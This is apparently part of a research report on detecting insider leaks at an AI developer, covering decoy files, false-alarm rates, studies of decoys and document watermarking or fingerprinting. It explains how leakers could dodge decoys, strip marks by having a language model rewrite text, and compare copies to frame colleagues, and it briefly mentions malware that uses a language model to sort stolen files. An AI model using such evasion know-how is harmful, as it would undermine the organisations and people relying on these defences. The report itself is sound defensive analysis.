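Few studies have measured these rates for people at work. *Active authentication using file system decoys and user behavior modeling* (Voris, Song and colleagues, 2019) reports at most one false alarm per 40 hours of computer use in a study of 160 people. That figure covers decoys and behaviour profiling together, so decoys alone may have produced far fewer false alarms. At the upper limit, 3,000 people each working 40 hours a week could set off 3,000 false alarms a week, which is far too many for a large company.

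### How far the "no false alarms" claim holds

Suppliers and researchers often say that honeytokens cause almost no false alarms, because nobody has a legitimate reason to touch one. Weinberg (2026) calls any interaction with a genuine decoy an "unambiguous policy violation" in *PHANTOM*, which describes a program that generates fake credentials to fit a particular organisation. The experiment scored how believable the fakes were but didn't count false alarms. More believable fakes could even cause more false alarms, because a colleague who can't tell a fake credential from a real one may try to use it.

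The claim is most plausible when the trigger requires a deliberate act, such as signing in with a fake password. DefenderAdmin's experience before the 2022 change supports it. But the other administrator's list included 20 alerts for sign-in activity, apparently from harmless machines. Microsoft's *Detections improvements to reduce noise and improve accuracy* (2025) also listed the sign-in alert among detections that the company was adjusting to reduce false positives. When just reading or looking something up can trigger an alert, the Microsoft episode contradicts the claim.

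An alert that fires when somebody opens a decoy checkpoint is one of the triggers more prone to false alarms. A company could put a fake password in the same folder and treat its use as much stronger evidence. A careful thief would not use the password, so the company would still need the weaker alert.

Administrators can also exclude sources they know to be harmless, as a Microsoft employee suggested in the forum. This prevents many false alarms, because programs such as backups touch the same decoys repeatedly. But each exclusion also creates a way to avoid detection. Liongard's suggested filter ignores any program with one of two file names, so an insider could escape the alert by giving a program one of those names. Exclusions also need updating as software changes. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly found in its trials that deception tools need constant fine-tuning, according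 to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*.

The best reply to the base-rate argument accepts the arithmetic but holds that an alert need not be conclusive. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gave similar advice about lie detectors. It considered 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, and a test more accurate than the evidence for polygraphs would justify. The test would catch 8 spies at a threshold that also failed 1,598 innocent people, and 2 spies at a threshold that failed only 39. The report concluded that if agencies screen staff this way at all, a failed test should be grounds only for a detailed investigation, not for action against the employee.

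This advice suits canaries better than polygraphs. The committee pointed out that doctors can follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one, but that polygraph examiners have no such second test. After a canary alert, investigators have a particular account, machine, program and time to check. They may be able to clear the employee within minutes if the log shows that the program was a backup job, but the case against the employee becomes much stronger if the same account copied 40 gigabytes an hour later.

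The reply is weaker when a person did open the file. Investigators can show that a researcher opened a fake checkpoint on Tuesday evening, but an innocent researcher and a leaker can both say they were curious. Investigators may find nothing else in the logs to distinguish the two, particularly if the leaker passes on secrets in conversation.

### What the alerts cost to investigate

Whether 15 alerts a year about innocent people is too many depends on how long each one takes. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an analyst spends two hours on each alert and can clear 12 of the 15 innocent people from the logs. The other three each need a full 40-hour investigation, with interviews and an examination of their devices, as does the leaker if the decoys catch one. On average, the company spends 31 hours a year on first checks and 144 on full investigations, a total of 175 hours, or a little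 over a month of one person's work. The first check raises the chance that a person still under suspicion is the leaker from 4 per cent to about 17 per cent.

In the ideal case, where touches on the two decoys are independent, the two-decoy rule would cut the work by 159 hours a year, to about 16. It would also lower the chance of catching a thief from 60 to 36 per cent. The hours saved are a poor reason for a frontier AI developer to accept that drop, so on hours alone it should investigate single touches.

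Investigation hours grow quickly when software sets off the alerts. At two hours each, DefenderAdmin's 185 machines would have taken 370 hours, more than twice the yearly total in the example. Voris and colleagues reported an upper limit of 3,000 alerts a week, which would occupy 150 analysts full time. The National Research Council warned that finding a few real threats among many people who fail a test is expensive and slow. Under the council's more sensitive setting, 1,606 investigations of 40 hours each would take about 31 working years.

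Analysts may stop taking alerts seriously well before they run out of time to investigate them. Axelsson drew on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. At the time, no one had run such experiments with intrusion detectors. An analyst who sees one canary alert every three or four weeks may well treat each with care at first, but will probably pay less attention to the next one after two years and 30 false alarms.

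An insider who has recognised a decoy could deliberately cause false alarms by posting a link to it in a busy chat channel, where 50 colleagues might open it. *The Impact of Exposed Passwords on Honeyword Efficacy* (2023), a study of decoy passwords, discusses deliberate false alarms of this kind and warns that repeated false positives may lead a site to ignore the defence or switch it off. Responding more leniently to alarms reduces the disruption, but a real theft then gets the same lenient response.

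Investigation hours also don't measure the harm to the three innocent people a year who have to explain themselves to the security team. A company can limit this harm by checking the logs before it approaches anyone, telling as few people as possible, and asking people about the file before asking about their loyalty.

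## Controlled experiments with decoy files

Researchers can plant decoy files and measure how likely thieves and innocent people are to touch them. In one experiment, all 40 people who searched somebody else's computer for valuable information touched a decoy within ten minutes, but they didn't know their way around the files. There is much less evidence on detecting employees who misuse files they work with every day, which is the harder problem for an AI developer.

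### Impostors on an unfamiliar computer

*Decoy Document Deployment for Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem and Stolfo, 2011) describes experiments that tested decoys against impostors, people who use somebody else's account. *Towards Effective Masquerade Attack Detection* (Ben Salem, 2012) describes the same experiments in more detail.

Ben Salem set up a lab computer as if it belonged to a participant's co-worker. It held more than 100,000 files, at least 80 of which contained personal information that a thief could use. The files included 10, 20, 30 or 40 decoys, such as fake tax returns, medical records and credit card statements. For each number of decoys, ten people searched the computer for information they could turn into money. They didn't know it contained decoys.

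Each decoy carried a hidden code, computed from the file's contents with a secret key. Software on the computer checked for this code whenever a program loaded a file, and raised an alert if someone read, copied or zipped a decoy. Ben Salem gave the real files random codes that looked like the decoys' codes, so a thief couldn't find the decoys by searching for files with a code.

To measure accidental touches, 52 computer science students in four groups of 13 planted decoys on their own computers and used the computers normally for about a week. The table combines the two studies.

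| Decoys on the computer | Alerts from ten impostors | Average time before detection | Accidental touches by 13 rightful users in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56 | 3.6 minutes | 2 |
| 20 | 71 | 1.2 minutes | 6 |
| 30 | 90 | 1.6 minutes | 9 |
| 40 | 96 | 1.3 minutes | 24 |

All 40 impostors touched at least one decoy, 17 of them in the first minute. If one impostor in ten normally escaped detection, the chance of catching all 40 would be 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5 per cent, so the true detection rate under these conditions is probably above 90 per cent.

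The impostors can't have hit the decoys by chance. With 10 decoys among 100,000 files, someone opening files at random would have to open about 6,700 to have an even chance of touching one. The ten people in that group set off 56 alerts in total, and each touched a decoy within ten minutes.

The location of the decoys made the difference. Ben Salem had put them where the 52 students most often put their own decoys, mainly in folders on the desktop and under "My Documents". The three decoys that impostors were most likely to open were all on the desktop, in folders called "Important", "Notes" and "Insurance". One of them was a set of medical test results. Although the impostors were looking for money, they opened it more often than financial documents in less visible places. About 88 per cent of touches came from browsing folders and 12 per cent from a search tool. Nobody touched nine of the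 40 decoys.

The two people who took longest to detect looked in unusual places. One wanted online banking details and went to the web browser's bookmarks. The other assumed anything important would be in the administrator's files. Their computers held 40 and 30 decoys, so a large number of decoys didn't make up for having few in the places they searched.

Ben Salem also compared people told to steal with people given a benign or neutral scenario. Three groups of ten used the co-worker's computer, which held 30 decoys. Those told to steal touched nine decoys each on average, while the other two groups touched almost none. This is good evidence that the decoys were touched because someone was searching, and not just because a stranger was using the computer. A curious colleague who searches without meaning to steal anything would probably look much more like the group told to steal.

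For an AI developer, the experiment reasonably models an intruder with a researcher's stolen password or a visitor using an unlocked laptop.

### How often rightful users touch their own decoys

The 52 students touched their decoys 41 times in about a week, even though they had planted and named the files themselves. Ben Salem had encouraged them to choose names that would tempt only a stranger. One student, who knew nobody named Sylvia, called a decoy "TaxReturnSylvia.pdf". Such names help a person avoid the file, but a media player that scans the "My Music" folder for new songs reads every file there. The "Downloads" folder was even worse, with nine false alarms, though one student caused eight of them.

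Ben Salem concluded that accidental touches increase faster than the number of decoys. The evidence is weak because one student made 9 of the 24 touches in the group with 40 decoys. Without that student, the group had about three touches per 100 decoys, compared with about two in the groups with 20 and 30 decoys.

Placement seems to matter more than the number of decoys. One decoy caught 28 impostors, and the students who put decoys in the same place never touched them by accident. Decoys in four other places caught nobody and caused several false alarms. Ben Salem recommended 20 decoys as the best compromise. Compared with 10, they cut the average time before detection by two thirds but tripled the accidental touches. Using more than 20 didn't speed up detection.

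Even the lowest rate, two touches a week among 13 people, would cause trouble in a large company, since it corresponds to about 460 a week among 3,000 employees. A fake checkpoint on a restricted server should attract far fewer, because the students' decoys sat in folders that they and their software used constantly. But the result is a good reason not to fill every researcher's laptop with decoys.

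Ben Salem combined decoys with a profile of how each user searches for files, to try to reduce false alarms. The program measured how many files a person touched, how often they used search tools, and how much of their activity was moving between folders. It then compared each two-minute period with that person's past behaviour. The profile alone flagged every period in which an impostor was active, but also 1.12 per cent of the periods in which the rightful user was. An eight-hour day contains 240 such periods, so each employee would cause two or three false alarms a day. When Ben Salem used decoy touches to check the periods the profile had flagged, the false-alarm rate fell by about a third, to 0.77 per cent. That is still far too high for a company with thousands of staff.

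### Intruders lured from the internet

Bowen and colleagues tested their decoys on real intruders. They set up computers on Columbia University's network with home directories for three invented people, filled these with genuine documents under changed names, and added decoys with names such as "stolen passwords" and "credit card". The first intruders were automated password-guessing programs, which served only to take over the machines and attack others. The researchers therefore posted working usernames and passwords on web forums and chat channels, and made the posts look like a novice's mistake.

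Twenty visitors logged in during the first week, most within eight hours of a post. Nearly all opened decoys among the first few files they looked at. Five set off an alarm, which happened only when somebody tried to use a login from a decoy. Three tried a fake Gmail account, one changed the password on another, and one tried a fake university account. Visitors also tried at least twice to copy decoys to another computer.

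Some visitors were merely curious, and the researchers couldn't tell which, so five out of 20 isn't the share of thieves detected. An alarm triggered by opening a decoy would have caught nearly everybody, including the curious. Requiring someone to use a stolen login produced fewer alerts but much stronger evidence. The study had no comparison group, and it couldn't measure false alarms because nobody had a legitimate reason to be on the machines. The researchers acknowledged that they had no good way to test their system on traitors, meaning insiders who use their own accounts.

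They left beacons out of this study because the computers had no programs that could open the documents properly, and they considered the value of beacons self-evident. In a separate test, Bowen and colleagues sent documents with beacons to random internet users and asked them to open the files. When people used Adobe's or Microsoft's own software, the beacon sent its signal in 21 of 22 cases. It failed in all four cases where they used other software (Apple's Preview, a Linux PDF viewer, Google Docs and OpenOffice). The recipients were cooperative and mostly used Windows. A leaker at an AI developer may not cooperate or use Windows, and software has changed a lot since 2009, so a company would have to repeat the test with the programs its own staff use.

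Later experiments also used outsiders. In *Using decoy documents to detect masquerade attacks*, Berdychowski exposed a server with decoy documents to hackers on the internet and concluded that decoys can effectively complement ordinary intrusion detection. In *Towards Identifying Human Actions, Intent, and Severity of APT Attacks*, Chacon, McKeown and Macfarlane (2020) pointed out that several earlier authors, including Spitzner, had argued that honeytokens work but had not demonstrated it. Their own demonstration lasted about an hour and a half and involved one professional penetration tester, someone paid to break into systems to find their weaknesses.

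Chacon and colleagues wanted to distinguish human intruders from automated tools. One of their decoys was a fake login hidden in the code of a web page, with part of the email address missing, which a person could guess but the automated tools of the time could not. They concluded that decoys like this can separate the two kinds of attack, but they had only one tester, which is hardly enough to establish how reliably. AI agents can now complete an email address too, so use of the login no longer shows that a person was involved.

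### Authorised people who misuse records

Shabtai and colleagues (2016), in *Behavioral study of users when interacting with active honeytokens*, studied people who had permission to open the decoys, which made them more like real insiders. As Landsborough and colleagues describe the experiment, students played bankers who earned a commission on each loan they approved. They could earn a larger commission by breaking the rules and sending the customer to a private lender. Some of the loan requests were fakes designed to pay especially well if diverted.

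Only diverting a fake request counted as misuse, so a student could read one and handle it honestly without showing any sign of wrongdoing. This avoids the main source of false alarms in Ben Salem's study, where loading a file was enough to raise an alarm.

Landsborough and colleagues report that when fakes made up 20 per cent of the list, they helped detect 100 per cent of the loans sent to the private lender. This figure counts loans rather than students, so it is puzzling if taken literally. A fake request exposes the student who diverts it but raises no alert about the genuine loans that student diverts. The figure makes more sense if every student who cheated diverted at least one fake, since the bank could then check the rest of that student's loans.

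A high detection rate is plausible with so many fakes. If a cheating student picks loans without regard to which are fake, each one has an 80 per cent chance of being genuine. The chance that at least one of m diverted loans is fake is then

1 − 0.8ᵐ.

| Loans diverted | Chance that at least one is fake |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |
| 21 | 99% |

The actual chances of being caught should have been higher because the fakes offered large commissions. But someone who cheats only once has a good chance of escaping detection, and a leak of model weights or a training recipe may well happen only once.

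An AI developer also couldn't make a fifth of its material fake. Researchers build on each other's results, so if one in five training recipes were false, they would waste expensive experiments and soon stop trusting the archive. A banker, who deals with one customer at a time, loses only a few minutes on an invented one. Decoys suit records that people process in large numbers and treat separately, which at an AI company might include customer accounts, access credentials or requests to use a model, but probably not research findings.

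### Telling people about the decoys

Telling staff about decoys might deter some thieves but teach others to be careful. Shabtai and colleagues tested this by telling some participants in advance that the database contained honeytokens and that the bank would monitor them. To the researchers' surprise, these participants behaved no differently from the others.

This suggests that the warning neither discouraged misuse nor helped people avoid the fakes. Two differences limit how far the result applies to a company. Students who divert a loan in a role-play don't risk their jobs or a criminal charge, so the threat of detection may have meant little to them. They also had a list of tempting requests and no easy way to check which were real, whereas a researcher who hears about decoys can stick to familiar files.

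In the Tularosa study, more than 130 professional penetration testers attacked a computer network. The researchers varied whether the network contained decoy computers and whether they told the testers that deception might be in use, giving four combinations. A 2021 analysis by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found that the testers' behaviour changed most when decoys were present and the testers had been warned, compared with when there were no decoys and no warning.

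The two results don't necessarily conflict. Shabtai and colleagues examined whether people misuse data, while the Tularosa study examined how far attackers get. The professionals had agreed to attack the network, so a warning couldn't persuade them to stay honest, but it could make them doubt what they found and spend time checking it. They also had the experience to know what a decoy might look like, which the students probably lacked.

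The two experiments suggest that a company loses little by announcing that it uses decoys, as long as it doesn't reveal which files are fake. Warned students did no better at avoiding the fakes, and the decoys were still of some use against warned professionals. This fits RAND's advice to tell staff about monitoring but keep the individual honeypots secret. The exception is a careful insider who needs only their own project's files, because a warning could help them by confirming that browsing is dangerous. No experiment here included such a person. Neither experiment shows that a warning deters employees from leaking.

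### Whether people can recognise a fake

Bowen and colleagues proposed a precise test of how believable a decoy is. A person receives two documents, one real and one fake, and has to pick the real one from their contents alone. The decoy is perfectly believable if the person picks correctly with probability ½.

They argued that believability often matters less than an interesting file name, since a thief may have to open a document to find out whether it is real, and opening it sets off the alarm. Ben Salem agreed about impostors but made an exception for insiders with legitimate access. An insider opening a file proves little. Taking the file out of the company or using its contents is better evidence, but insiders will do that only if they believe the file is real. A fake checkpoint full of random numbers can therefore work against an intruder on a forbidden server, but a fake training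 recipe has to convince an expert who may have years of experience with real ones.

Shabtai and colleagues found that a program can generate fake records that people have difficulty telling from real ones. According to Landsborough and colleagues, one of the Shabtai experiments used profiles of invented people, with fields such as age, country, eye colour, job title and education. A program can learn from real records which combinations of these details are common. An internal research memo is much harder to fake because it refers to experiments, colleagues and meetings that readers know about. Someone who attended the meeting described in a fake memo may recognise the memo as false.

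Ready-made decoys can also fail simply because they resemble one another. The testers who found the hidden link in Thinkst's PDF also found that the company's fake Amazon access keys shared a string of characters. Its decoy documents came from one template and had the same file size and old creation dates. An attacker who has examined one such document can write a short program to find the rest. Bowen and colleagues had anticipated this problem and recommended making decoys different enough that seeing many of them would not help a thief spot the next.

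Language models could help with both problems, because a model can read a company's documents and write any number of new ones in the same style. PHANTOM, Weinberg's 2026 program, has a similar aim but uses fixed rules instead of a language model to insert an organisation's domain name, service names and database addresses into fake credentials. Weinberg compared 32 of these with 32 made from generic templates, covering eight kinds of credential for four invented organisations. PHANTOM's fakes scored an average of 0.78 for believability, against 0.58 for the generic ones.

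Weinberg also reports that acceptance by human evaluators rose from 6.2 to 100 per cent, but no human evaluated the fakes. A formula produced the "human acceptance" score, and more than half of the score depended on how well a fake fitted the organisation. The program then counted a fake as having fooled human reviewers if its overall believability score was at least 0.65. The three scanners that tried to spot the fakes were also simulated.

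The comparison is largely circular because the scoring program gives points for names specific to the organisation, and PHANTOM inserts those names. The program also misses mistakes that an engineer could notice. According to Weinberg's description, PHANTOM makes Amazon access keys by adding 17 characters to the prefix "AKIA", but genuine keys have 16 characters after the prefix. The scoring program accepted the longer keys because it checked for the same wrong length.

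Weinberg acknowledges that a study with security professionals would give stronger evidence. The paper also suggests that a language model would achieve a broadly similar score, but the experiment didn't include one. PHANTOM is therefore a plausible way to avoid generic decoys, but its results don't show whether fakes written by language models would fool anyone.

The test that Bowen and colleagues proposed would be a fairly easy way for an AI developer to find out whether its engineers can recognise decoy memos. The developer could show engineers 100 pairs of internal memos, one real and one written by a model, and ask which is real. Engineers who were only guessing would get 59 or more right less than 5 per cent of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the fakes are recognisable. The memos should cover the engineers' own projects as well as others, because people who know the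 work are the most likely to spot a fake and are also the people the company most needs to fool.

### After a document gets out

In *Honey Sheets*, Lazarov, Onaolapo and Stringhini (2016) studied what strangers do with a leaked document. They created five Google spreadsheets with fake payroll data, including names, salaries and bank account numbers, and posted links to them twice a day on Pastebin, a website where anyone can publish text. Anyone with a link could open and edit the spreadsheet. Each spreadsheet contained nine links that appeared to lead to payment pages. A hidden script reported each visit and change by email.

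For the first 46 days, the researchers posed as a hacker showing off stolen data, and the spreadsheets received 112 visits. For the next 26 days, they posed as an employee who had meant to send the link to a colleague, and the spreadsheets received 53. Both stories drew about two visits a day, and the researchers found no significant difference between them. Over the 72 days, they recorded 28 changes to the spreadsheets and 174 clicks on the payment links, from 35 countries. One visitor wrote an insult, replaced the links with a search for "minions" and made the spreadsheet unusable, apparently without clicking any payment links.

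The researchers thought most visitors were curious people or unsophisticated criminals, partly because they made little effort to hide. These visitors differ from a competitor or an intelligence service that receives stolen research privately.

Even so, the experiment illustrates that when a document stays on a company's own servers or in its cloud account, the defender can see visits from outside as long as people follow the original link. Lazarov and colleagues noted that they could not track anyone who made a copy and read it offline, unless that person later clicked a link inside it. A careful leaker would send a copy instead of the link, so the defender would never see a visit to the original.

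The reports also showed only that strangers were reading the document. They couldn't have shown who leaked it, because everybody used the same link to a given spreadsheet. A company could learn more by giving each employee a different link, but the link would then be a copy-specific mark, which the leaker could remove by sharing only the text.

### From students and intruders to AI researchers

The experiments differ from a leak at an AI developer mainly in what the participants knew about the files and what they had permission to do.

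| Experiment | People who faced the decoys | Familiar with the files? | Allowed to open them? | What set off the alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowen and colleagues | 20 visitors lured from the internet | No | No | Using a login from a decoy |
| Ben Salem and Stolfo | 40 people acting as impostors | No | No | Reading, copying or zipping a decoy |
| Shabtai and colleagues | Students acting as bankers | Only through the task | Yes | Diverting a fake loan |
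| Lazarov and colleagues | Visitors to a public website | No | Anyone with the link could | Opening or changing the spreadsheet, or clicking on a link |

Ben Salem's high detection rate depended on participants having to search for files. Researchers at an AI company know where their project's code and results are, so they can copy them without looking through folders called "Important". The participants also had just one session on the computer, while an employee can spread a theft over months. The extra time gives the employee more chances to touch a decoy by accident, but also to learn what normal files look like and which ones colleagues use.

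The results apply better when an employee goes outside their own area. A researcher on one team who wants another team's training recipe has to search much as an impostor does, and may be just as likely to open a well-placed decoy. A departing employee who zipped a whole project folder containing a decoy would also trigger Ben Salem's alert, even if they never looked at the decoy. Colleagues who copy the folder for their work would trigger the same alert, so the company would still need to know where the copy went.

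Shabtai and colleagues provide the best model for detecting leaks by people using their own permissions, because they treated misuse rather than access as the warning sign. The equivalent at an AI developer would be an alert when someone uses a fake password or sends a decoy document outside the company. Such alerts work only if the leaker takes a decoy. If the share of decoys is far below the one in five that the students faced, a leaker who takes a single document will usually take a real one.

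Better evidence would be hard to get from real cases. In *On the Design and Execution of Cyber-Security User Studies*, Ben Salem and Stolfo point out that few organisations admit to insider attacks, because they worry about liability and their market value. They also criticise user studies of insiders and impostors for lacking rigour.

An AI developer could run a more relevant experiment on its own systems. It could ask volunteers from the research staff to collect the material they would take to a competitor, first from their own projects and then from other teams' work, without telling them where the decoys are. Meanwhile, it could count how many of their colleagues touch the same decoys during ordinary work. If there were 29 volunteers and all of them touched a decoy, the company could be about 95 per cent confident of detecting at least 90 per cent of people who search in the same way.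 The number of volunteers who could gather what they wanted from their own projects without touching a decoy would probably be more informative.

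## Tests of copy-specific marks in documents

A researcher who leaks only their own project's files may never touch a decoy, but those files can already contain a copy-specific mark. In tests, some marks survived copying and others survived printing and photography, but rewriting by a language model destroyed most of them. False facts should survive rewriting better, but they are also the marks most likely to mislead honest colleagues.

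### How to issue a document in many versions

A canary trap for a document takes four steps:

1. An editor finds places where two forms are equally acceptable, such as "began" and "started", and labels one form 0 and the other 1.
2. A program assigns each recipient a different pattern of 0s and 1s and produces the matching copy.
3. The company stores the list of names and patterns where the recipients can't reach it.
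4. If the text appears outside, an investigator reads off the forms it contains and looks for recipients whose patterns match.

A document with two possible variants at each of 12 places has 2¹² = 4,096 versions, enough to give each of 3,000 recipients a different one. If a newspaper quotes a passage containing four of those places, about 3,000 / 2⁴ ≈ 188 recipients still match. A passage with eight places would leave about 12 recipients, and identifying a single recipient takes all 12 places.

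Twelve places with two possible wordings each give 4,096 patterns, which is barely enough when 3,000 are in use. If a reporter changes "began" to "started" at one of those places, there is a 73 per cent chance that the altered pattern belongs to another recipient. With 24 places there are nearly 17 million patterns, and the chance falls to about 0.02 per cent. The investigator would usually find no exact match, realise that the text had been changed, and look for the closest pattern.

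### Marks in the shapes of letters

A mark in the layout changes no words, so it suits contracts and confidential files that nobody may reword. *TRACE* (2026) describes how to hide one bit, a 0 or 1, in the shape of a letter. A program moves the end of a stroke slightly closer to or further from another point in the letter. To read the bit, a program measures that distance and compares it with a threshold.

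Across five fonts and six sizes, the program read 91 to 100 per cent of bits correctly from screenshots, 89 to 100 per cent from printed and scanned pages, and 86 to 100 per cent from photographs of printed pages. Random guessing would get 50 per cent right. Accuracy was lowest for small type, especially in a Chinese font.

In photographs of 12-point Arial, 95.8 per cent of bits were read correctly. If errors are independent, a 12-bit pattern would be read without error only 60 per cent of the time. But a line with 60 suitable letters can hold the pattern five times, and a majority vote on each bit would raise the chance to about 99 per cent. An employee who photographs a printed memo could therefore still be identified. If they copy the text into an email, the email program draws the letters in its own font and the mark disappears.

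### Layered canary documents

Hidden characters have the opposite strengths, since they survive copying and pasting but don't show up in a picture. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries*, combined several kinds in one file to detect uploads of sensitive documents to AI services, either by employees or by malware that uses a language model to sort stolen files. A filter at the service searches each upload for a registered identifier before the model reads it.

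Raz and colleagues marked existing documents with three layers: special spaces that look like ordinary ones, zero-width characters, and Cyrillic letters that look identical to Latin ones. They also used the small language model GPT-2 to write synthetic documents whose word choices encoded the identifier, and added the zero-width characters and Cyrillic letters to these as well. They then put 100 documents of each type through several kinds of processing and counted how often at least one layer still gave the correct identifier.

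| Processing | Existing documents, three layers of hidden characters | Synthetic documents, with a mark in the wording too |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reflowing lines | 100% | 99% |
| Routine clean-up by a website or program | 100% | 99% |
| Clean-up aimed at hidden characters | 0% | 97% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The decoders raised no false alarms in 800 attempts on unmarked documents. Adding layers didn't always help. When the researchers added the special spaces to the synthetic documents, recovery after targeted clean-up fell from 97 per cent to zero, because the clean-up deleted those spaces and the decoder for the wording needs the exact text.

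The study didn't test retyping. Someone who retypes a page leaves out the hidden characters, and a few typing errors could well spoil the mark in the wording, since removing punctuation and capital letters was enough to reduce its recovery from 100 per cent to zero. A short quotation may also contain none of the identifier in the special spaces, which occupies only the first 72 spaces of a document and so doesn't reach the second page.

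In a demonstration, the filter recognised a canary among 288 files and cut off AI-driven ransomware from its language model before the ransomware encrypted anything. The researchers ran this once with each type of document. The result is good evidence that the filter can work when a cooperating AI service, or a proxy in front of it, checks the upload, but much weaker evidence about leaks to a journalist or competitor, who has no reason to run the filter.

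A frontier AI developer faces an unusual difficulty because the outside AI services its staff might use mostly belong to competitors. It could still run the filter on its own assistants and on traffic leaving its network. To trace a recipient as well as a file, it would need to register a separate identifier for each copy.

### Marks in the wording

Older watermarking methods, which swap synonyms or rearrange sentences, carry only one or two bits per sentence. In *Robust Multi-bit Text Watermark with LLM-based Paraphrasers*, Xu, Jia and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to rephrase text in subtly different styles. One model produces the sentences that stand for 0, and the other produces those that stand for 1. A third model predicts which of the two produced each sentence in the finished text.

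The method fitted about 5.6 bits into 128 tokens, or one bit per 23 tokens. The table shows how many bits the third model read correctly and what that implies for a 12-bit pattern if errors are independent.

| What happened to the marked text | Bits read correctly | Chance that all 12 bits are right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 59% |
| Translation into Spanish and back | 82% | 9% |
| Rewriting by Pegasus, a paraphrasing model | 74% | 3% |
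| Rewriting by Llama 2, a general language model | 71% | 2% |

When the researchers trained the reader on altered text, its accuracy on text rewritten by Llama 2 rose to 85 per cent, which would give it a 14 per cent chance of recovering all 12 bits. Llama 2 was a small model from 2023, and a current model might keep less of the original style.

Xu and colleagues explain that rewriting is so destructive because the mark must leave the meaning unchanged. It can therefore lie only in word choice and style, which a paraphrase replaces. In the extreme case, a paraphrase could happen to restore the original, unmarked text, leaving nothing for a detector to find.

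An investigator can still identify the leaker from a long document without recovering every bit. An innocent recipient's pattern matches the leaked text in about half the places, while the leaker's matches in 71 per cent even after Llama 2 has rewritten the text. With 3,000 recipients and a 1 per cent limit on the chance of accusing anyone innocent, the investigator would need about 110 bits to catch the leaker half the time. At 23 tokens per bit, that takes about 1,900 words. The estimate assumes that the rewriting keeps the sentences in order, so it wouldn't apply to a summary, which drops many of them.

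Newer methods may do better. *AliMark* (2026) works with the meaning of sentences so that the mark can withstand paraphrase, and *WeaveMark* (2026) improves recovery of a user's identifier from short or edited texts. Both mark text as a language model generates it, so to use either on a memo that a person wrote, a company would have to let a model rewrite the memo for each recipient.

Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of rewriting in *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* and found that it works well on prose. But it can drop details. In their sample passage from Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge tells the ghost that it may be a bit of beef, a blot of mustard, a crumb of cheese or a piece of potato, and the marked version leaves out the cheese. A similar omission from a list of known weaknesses in a model's safeguards could do real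 damage.

Their detector can also test whether a text carries the mark made with one particular secret key. An unmarked text would score as highly as the Dickens passage about once in 59,000 tries. If a company gave each of 3,000 recipients a separate key and tested a text against every key, the chance of at least one false match that strong would be about 5 per cent.

None of these researchers used an AI developer's internal documents. Xu and colleagues trained their method on news-like web pages, and its accuracy fell from 96 to 91 per cent on a mixed collection that includes a lot of structured text. Its accuracy would probably be lower still on research notes full of code, tables and formulas.

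### Marks in the facts

*A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) describes how investigators use barium meals, versions of the information that differ in what they report, to infer a leaker from newspaper accounts without needing the original wording. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), a study of how to trace AI agents to the accounts that run them, likewise distinguishes lexical from semantic canaries. A lexical canary is a particular sequence of words and stops matching when someone rewrites it, while a semantic canary can survive rewriting because it lies in meaning, style, behaviour or structure.

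If each copy of a report gives a different date for the same meeting, the date should survive retyping, translation and paraphrase if the leaker includes it, but a summary may omit it. With 12 facts that each have two versions, a summary that keeps four of them leaves 188 suspects, the same number as a short quotation.

The investigator must also be able to recognise the false fact when it appears elsewhere. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined 2,000 documents from Poison Fountain, a feed of deliberately faulty technical material, and found that web searches for their distinctive strings could not show where they had spread. Each confirmed defect appeared in only one document, and a match elsewhere could be ordinary text or code. A company with a list of its planted details is in a better position, but a false version number in a competitor's code could still be a typing error.

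The table below combines the test results with inferences from how each mark works. None of these studies tested manual retyping or false facts.

| Mark | Screenshot or photograph | Copied text | Retyping | Rewriting by a model | Danger to honest readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shapes | Mostly survives | Lost | Lost | Lost | Very low |
| Hidden characters | Lost | Usually survives | Lost | Lost | May break searches and code |
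| Choice of words | Survives | Survives | Survives if accurate | Mostly lost in short texts | Small changes of meaning |
| Facts | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives if the rewrite includes the fact | Errors in real work |

### When recipients compare their copies

Two recipients who compare their copies can find every mark that differs, which is about six if each copy has 12 random marks. Boneh and Shaw pointed out in *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* that colluders can then alter those marks to hide who they are. Choosing between two options for each of six marks gives 64 possible versions. If 3,000 of the 4,096 possible patterns are in use, about 45 of those versions match the copies of innocent colleagues, so even a random mixture has roughly a 70 per cent chance of incriminating one of them.

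Boneh and Shaw designed codes that can still identify a colluder. Such codes depend on the marking assumption, which holds that colluders can't change a mark where all their copies agree, because they don't know it is there. *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (Tardos, 2003) presents a much shorter code that relies on chance. For each marked place in the document, a program draws a probability, usually close to 0 or 1, and uses it to choose each recipient's bit, so most recipients get the common form and a few get the rare one.

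The investigator can trace a leaked copy with a later version of this code by giving each recipient a score. Recipients gain points for each mark where their copy matches the leaked text, with more points for matching a rare form, and lose points where it differs. An innocent person's gains and losses roughly cancel out. The colluders had to take every form from one of their own copies, so their scores tend to rise as the number of marks grows.

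The number of two-way marks needed is

L = d × c² × ln(n/ε),

where c is the number of colluders, n is the number of recipients, ε is the acceptable chance of accusing anyone innocent, and d depends on the design of the code. Tardos's original design had d = 100. Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues, in *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought*, showed that a code about five times shorter would do at typical error rates. According to *Discrete Distributions in the Tardos Scheme, Revisited* (2013), later improvements reduced d to about 5.35 for large groups of colluders, and no code can get below 2 for such groups.

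For 3,000 recipients, two colluders and a 1 per cent chance of a false accusation, ln(3,000/0.01) is about 12.6. With d = 5.35, the code needs about 270 marks (5.35 × 4 × 12.6).

| Value of d | Marks needed against 2 colluders | Marks needed against 5 colluders |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (original design) | 5,045 | 31,529 |
| 5.35 (later designs) | 270 | 1,687 |
| 2 (theoretical minimum) | 101 | 631 |

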